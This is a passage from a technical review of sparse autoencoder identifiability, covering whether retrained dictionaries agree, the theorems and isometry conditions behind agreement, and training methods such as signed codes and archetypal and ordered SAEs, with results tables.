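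Nobody knows the right $k$ for a language model. It probably varies from input to input, whereas the recovery theorems assume exactly $K$ active features every time. Too large a $k$ is also a problem, because the extra places let a code include features that the network did not use. The change of objective therefore explains how parent and child features can coexist, but it does not let us tell from a trained SAE whether the network has the same hierarchy.

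The findings of Leask and colleagues fit both accounts. Their GPT-2 SAEs had an L1 penalty, so large ones should contain combined features. Peng and colleagues would describe the Einstein feature as a blend that should separate in an SAE with more features and more of them active. In their own SAEs, the directions for "a" prefixes became almost perpendicular at the largest size, with a median similarity of 0.01, down from 0.14 at a quarter of that size. The number of active features also doubled, so the cause is again uncertain. Applying a meta-SAE to TopK dictionaries with several values of $k$ would test the explanation directly.

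### From embeddings to the layers of a language model

All the evidence for persistence comes from embedding models, and there are reasons to expect less persistence inside a language model. An embedding summarises a complete text, whereas the activations in a middle layer each belong to a single token and include information about position, spelling and the next word as well as the topic. For example, the GPT-2 feature that fires early in a passage has no obvious equivalent in an embedding.

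Delisle and Tan found in ten language models that middle layers can also contain a dominant direction that makes TopK features unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues classified only about half of the features in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 as stable at a fixed dictionary size, and features that do not reappear after retraining are unlikely to persist across sizes.

Software also usually compares embeddings by similarity, while a network's later layers transform a middle layer's activations in many ways. A persistent feature in an embedding shows that the data and the sparsity rule favour it, but gives little evidence about which components the model used to compute the embedding.

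The tests with cities illustrate this limit. No SAE of any size could reliably detect a city's continent from the embedding of its name alone. Features for continents appeared only when Peng and colleagues embedded a question asking which continent the city is in. The model evidently had this information but did not encode it in the name's embedding in a form that a single feature could capture.

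The embedding results show that larger SAEs do not always replace broad features with narrower ones. A comparable experiment on language models would vary dictionary size, $k$ and seed separately on the activations of one layer, and match features by their strengths as well as their directions. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

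## Training methods that return the same dictionary

Researchers have added constraints to SAE training to make the results repeatable, and several of these make runs from different seeds agree more often. Constraints can do this by excluding wrong dictionaries, but they can also exclude the right one or give every run the same starting point.

### Stable directions, unstable codes

Most retraining studies compare only the directions that two runs learn. In their SAE paper, Nelson and colleagues also compare the codes, because identical dictionaries can still give different explanations of an input.

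Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). One encoder could represent the activation (4, 5) as 4 units of (1, 0) and 5 units of (0, 1). Another could use 2.24 units of (0.89, 0.45) and 4.47 units of (0.45, 0.89). Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly with two active features, but they share no features.

Nelson and colleagues prove a general version for any limit $k \geq 2$ on the number of active features. They construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder, another encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Their dictionary is extreme because all of its directions lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace, so the theorem shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

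*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also distinguishes identifying codes from identifying a dictionary. It adds that an SAE's encoder may rely on shortcuts specific to the training data instead of finding a principled sparse code.

### A condition that one can measure

The restricted isometry property would rule out such ambiguity, but nobody can check it for every combination of features. Nelson and colleagues replace it with an *approximate restricted isometry property* that covers only combinations that occur. Let $S$ be the set of features active on at least one of two independently drawn inputs. The dictionary has the property at level $\delta$ if, for almost every such $S$, it changes the squared length of every code that uses only features in $S$ by at most a fraction $\delta$.

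To measure it, they put the directions in $S$ into a matrix $D_S$ and consider the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $D_S^{T}D_S$. These all equal 1 if the directions are perpendicular and have length one. The score is the average squared deviation from 1:

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i (\lambda_i - 1)^2$$

Two directions 60 degrees apart have eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, so $\delta$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. The researchers use the $2k$ features with the largest raw values on each input because testing every pair of inputs would take too long. These features include the ones most easily confused with the active features.

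With $k = 40$ and 768 dimensions, random directions would score about 79/768, or 0.10. A standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, so features that compete for the same inputs overlap more than random directions do. Because the score is an average, a low score does not guarantee that the code is unambiguous. If two of the 80 directions were identical, the score would rise by only 0.025, but $\delta$ would be 1 and the code would be ambiguous.

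### When two SAEs must agree

The main theorem of Nelson and colleagues gives conditions under which two SAEs of the same size and sparsity must nearly coincide. Besides bounded activations, it assumes that:

- both SAEs reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most a small $\varepsilon$;
- both have the approximate isometry property with $\delta$ below 1;
- for every feature, some two inputs have only that feature in common;
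- the strengths of each combination of active features vary freely enough to fill some region of positive volume.

The two dictionaries then match up to order and sign, and so do the codes. The remaining differences shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

The proof first matches groups of features between the two SAEs. Among inputs with the same active features in one SAE, enough also share a set of active features in the other. Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs well, so the two groups span nearly the same subspace. The proof then matches individual features. If two groups in one SAE share only feature $i$, the corresponding groups in the other SAE also share exactly one feature, and its direction is close to that of $i$.

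After the conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues formalised the argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and found that the original condition on strengths was too weak. It guaranteed a varied batch of inputs with the same active features in one SAE, but the proof needs those inputs to have the same active features in the other SAE too. The volume condition fixes this. Lean checks the matching argument and the error bounds, while a conventional written proof derives the varied batch from the volume condition. While formalising the argument, they also found that they did not need to assume that any two features sometimes occur apart.

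The condition that two inputs share only one feature still excludes nested features, because any two inputs that activate a Labrador feature also activate the dog feature.

The theorem also applies only when errors are very small. For $k = 40$ and activations of length one, $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.007, whatever values the other constants take. The typical error of the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M was about 0.4. The theorem identifies properties that favour agreement, but it does not guarantee agreement for any SAE so far trained on a real model.

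### Signed codes, conditioning and a stronger encoder

Nelson and colleagues then changed the TopK SAE in three steps. They first allowed negative strengths and kept the $k$ largest in absolute value, so that one feature can represent both a concept and its opposite. Next they added the isometry score to the loss as a penalty. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that repeats the following update five times, starting from $z^{(0)} = 0$:

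$$z^{(i)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\bigl(M z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\bigr)$$

The learned matrix $M$ lets features that are already active change the strengths of other features, so the encoder can correct for overlap between them.

To compare two runs, the researchers matched their directions and then divided the number of features active in both codes by the number active in at least one. If each code has 40 active features and 23 are active in both, the agreement is 23/57, or 0.40. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it.

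| SAE | Synthetic data, random directions | Synthetic data, clustered directions | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 | Squared error on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.166 |
| Signed codes | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.177 |
| Conditioning penalty | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.179 |
| Multi-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.148 |

Each synthetic data point combined 40 of 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions. With signed codes, matched directions from different runs had an average similarity of 0.94 in the random case, but agreement between the codes was only 0.49. When a standard sparse coding algorithm computed the codes using the same dictionaries, agreement rose to 0.91. The low agreement was therefore mainly due to the encoder, and the multi-step version fixed this problem.

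These data favour signed codes, because about half of the true strengths are negative. An SAE with nonnegative codes would need 8,192 features to represent both positive and negative strengths, but the TopK SAE had only 4,096.

Results on real activations were less consistent. Signed codes raised the number of shared active features on Pythia from about 23 to 31 out of 40 but had almost no effect on the image model DINOv2. The penalty lowered the isometry score on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.11, close to the value for random directions, but agreement between the codes fell. With the sparse coding algorithm, agreement rose from 0.40 to 0.47 on these better-conditioned dictionaries, so the SAE's own encoder did not benefit from the improvement.

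The multi-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. Its disagreements may mostly involve weak features, because its codes differed less, measured by their strengths, than those of the TopK SAE (0.30 against 0.49).

### Directions confined to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every feature direction to be a weighted average of activations, so each direction lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every activation. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the method uses 32,000 cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance outside the hull of these centres.

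On DINOv2, with 2,000 features, the relaxed version explained 89.3 percent of the variance, almost the same as a TopK SAE. The average similarity between runs rose from 0.54 to 0.93. But the two most similar directions in the dictionary were only about 13 degrees apart, compared with 43 degrees for the TopK SAE. Directions this close together can make codes ambiguous even when the directions are stable.

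Fel and colleagues took the rule from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. In curve resolution, the pure spectra must lie on or outside the convex hull of the data, called the inner polygon, whereas the archetypal rule requires them to lie on or inside it. Both requirements can hold only if the data include a pure sample of every component.

The first worked example had no pure samples. Its only exact archetypal solution, the one with $a = b = 1/4$, treats samples 1 and 3 as the pure spectra. The rule makes the answer unique, but both spectra are mixtures.

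For an SAE, the rule may exclude very little. Fel and colleagues standardised their activations, which normally centres them on zero. The hull then surrounds the origin and contains a short vector in every direction. Larger strengths can make up for shorter vectors, so the rule alone would not exclude any direction.

The stability seems to come from the starting point instead. In the method's sample code, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) trained an ordinary TopK SAE from the same starting directions, without the archetypal rule. The table shows the paper's measure of instability, where lower is better.

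| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared initialization was the most stable, and the archetypal SAE had the worst reconstruction. As with the shared seed in Gemma Scope, agreement between these runs is only weak evidence that no other dictionary fits.

Archetypal SAEs did better on two tests with known answers. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, trained SAEs with one feature per object type, and measured how accurately the best feature detected each object. On DINOv2, Archetypal SAEs scored 95 percent and TopK SAEs scored 81 percent. A feature that never fires would score between 56 and 80 percent, depending on the number of object types.

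The other test compared learned features with directions that an image classifier certainly uses, the final-layer weights for each class. With 32,000 features on a vision transformer, the average similarity between each class direction and its best-matching feature was 0.50 for a relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.29 for a TopK SAE. This is better evidence of correctness than agreement between runs, though the shared start might also explain part of this gain.

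### Features in a fixed order

Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries. The first group of features must reconstruct the activations on its own, and so must each larger group that contains it. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends this to every position in the list of features. Its ordered SAE minimises the average reconstruction error over all list lengths $\ell$, using only the active features among the first $\ell$ for each reconstruction. Features that reduce the error most therefore tend to move to the front, which removes the freedom to list features in any order.

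Wang and colleagues state a theorem that every global minimum of this loss is the true dictionary, ordered by how often the features occur. The theorem assumes exact sparse codes and a large enough spark. A small example shows that these assumptions are not enough. Suppose about half of the inputs contain only feature A and the rest only feature B, each at strength 1, and the two directions are 30 degrees apart. The SAE can activate only one feature per input, and the two list lengths have equal weight. With the true features and codes, the average squared error is about 0.25, because the list of length one leaves out one feature. If the first feature instead points midway between A and B and represents both, the error is 0.07. The blend therefore has a lower loss than the true dictionary, and every successful run would return it.

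In the main experiment on synthetic data, the order helped considerably. The data had 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time:

| SAE | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The ordinary SAEs' dictionaries were more similar to each other than to the true dictionary. In another synthetic experiment with 32 features, ordered SAEs recovered the true features about as well as TopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

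On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 features, ordered SAEs had more stable early features than Matryoshka SAEs but lower average stability over the whole dictionary. On Pythia-70M, runs that started from the same weights but were trained on different text had an average similarity of about 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late features barely change during training, so the similarity of those features across runs may come from the shared starting weights.

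### Coupled encoders and smaller dictionaries

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) fixes the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions at one. If an activation consists only of 3 units of a feature's decoder direction, the encoder's raw value for that feature is 3, apart from the bias. In ordinary SAEs, this inner product is near one for many features and near zero for another large group. The near-zero features are less likely to appear in another SAE.

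The constraint made SAEs on Gemma-2-2B more similar across seeds and nearly eliminated dead features. The second effect may partly explain the first, because training can't move a feature toward the same direction in each run if the feature receives no gradient.

Jedryszek and Crook penalised large weights in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of live features that passed the strict test on encoders and decoders rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But about 90 percent of the features collapsed, leaving 1,699 of 16,384, so the number of shared features rose proportionally much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

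The smaller dictionary also seemed better for steering. Attempts succeeded 13.0 percent of the time with the penalised SAE and 6.3 percent with the ordinary SAE, counting only features for which a language model could write a valid description. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had a valid description, compared with 185 of 300 from the penalised SAE. If features without one count as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate falls to 8 percent. Jedryszek and Crook attribute the improvement mainly to pruning, and suspect that a small SAE trained without the penalty would learn similar features.

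Pooling also helps: Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable SAEs by combining features from several seeds.

### Repeatable and wrong

Principal component analysis (PCA) is as repeatable as the closely related singular value decomposition. Both fail on mixtures because their directions must be perpendicular. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) introduced the ordering rule that ordered SAEs extend in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*. They proved that, under this rule, the units of a simple autoencoder are identifiable and are exactly the principal components.

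In the first worked example, runs of PCA without centring have an average similarity of 1 to each other, but only 0.67 to the true spectra after the best matching.

A sparsity rule can also favour a wrong answer. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) mixed two sparse sources to produce correlated data. For a fine grid of candidate pairs of directions, they measured how sparse the codes were and how well each pair matched the true sources. The sparsest pairs did not match best, so a training program that maximised sparsity perfectly would return the same wrong answer every time. Sparsity and accuracy aligned after *whitening*, which removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance.

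A constraint can lead to the true dictionary only if that dictionary satisfies it. The chemist who assumed the wrong rate law got a unique answer, but it was wrong. Using signed codes means assuming that opposite directions represent a concept and its opposite, but a network could use them for unrelated concepts. Using an ordered SAE means assuming that the features which reduce the error most are real units and not blends. Testing either assumption requires known components, as in the collages, or interventions on the network, because more agreement between runs doesn't show that the assumption is true.

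### Which uses need a unique dictionary

Nelson and colleagues argue that identifiability is a minimum requirement because if two SAEs imply different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. This argument is persuasive for a specific claim about how a network reaches an answer, but less so when two dictionaries use different axes for the same plane, or each contain a different part of a larger set of real features.

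The same paper provides evidence for the alternative view that a dictionary only has to work for its purpose. Features from its four SAEs on Pythia detected labelled concepts with 90.6 to 90.9 percent accuracy, although agreement between codes ranged from 0.38 to 0.63.

That test may be too insensitive to reveal a difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that even the most reliable benchmark it examined was poor at distinguishing variants of one SAE design. Chanin also advises against two other tests that Nelson and colleagues used, which remove features and measure the effect on classifiers. When Chanin repeated one of them five times on a single SAE, the standard deviation was 18 percent of the average score. The benchmarks therefore cannot show whether stability makes a dictionary more useful.

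The need for uniqueness depends on whether some other test of the result is available.

| Use | What must return after retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a labelled concept | nothing | accuracy on new labelled examples tests the detector |
| Steering the output | nothing | one can measure the change and its side effects |
| Listing the features behind one answer | the code | different active features give a different explanation |
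| Comparing two models | the directions and codes of the features compared | otherwise a difference could come from the seed |
| Claiming that the network uses a feature | the feature, or a description equivalent to it | the claim is about the network, not about one SAE; it also needs an intervention |
| Concluding that a concept is absent | the whole dictionary, which must also be complete | another run might contain the concept |

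For detection and steering, a team can train one SAE, keep it fixed and test it on the task. A detector that works on familiar text may fail on unfamiliar text, so the tests have to cover the conditions of use.

Explanations of single answers are less stable. For the standard TopK SAE on Pythia, retraining would change about 17 of the 40 features listed for a typical token.

Uniqueness and completeness matter most in searches for unknown problems, because nobody has labelled examples of those problems. Many features appear in only one training run, so an auditor who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary might still find one in another.
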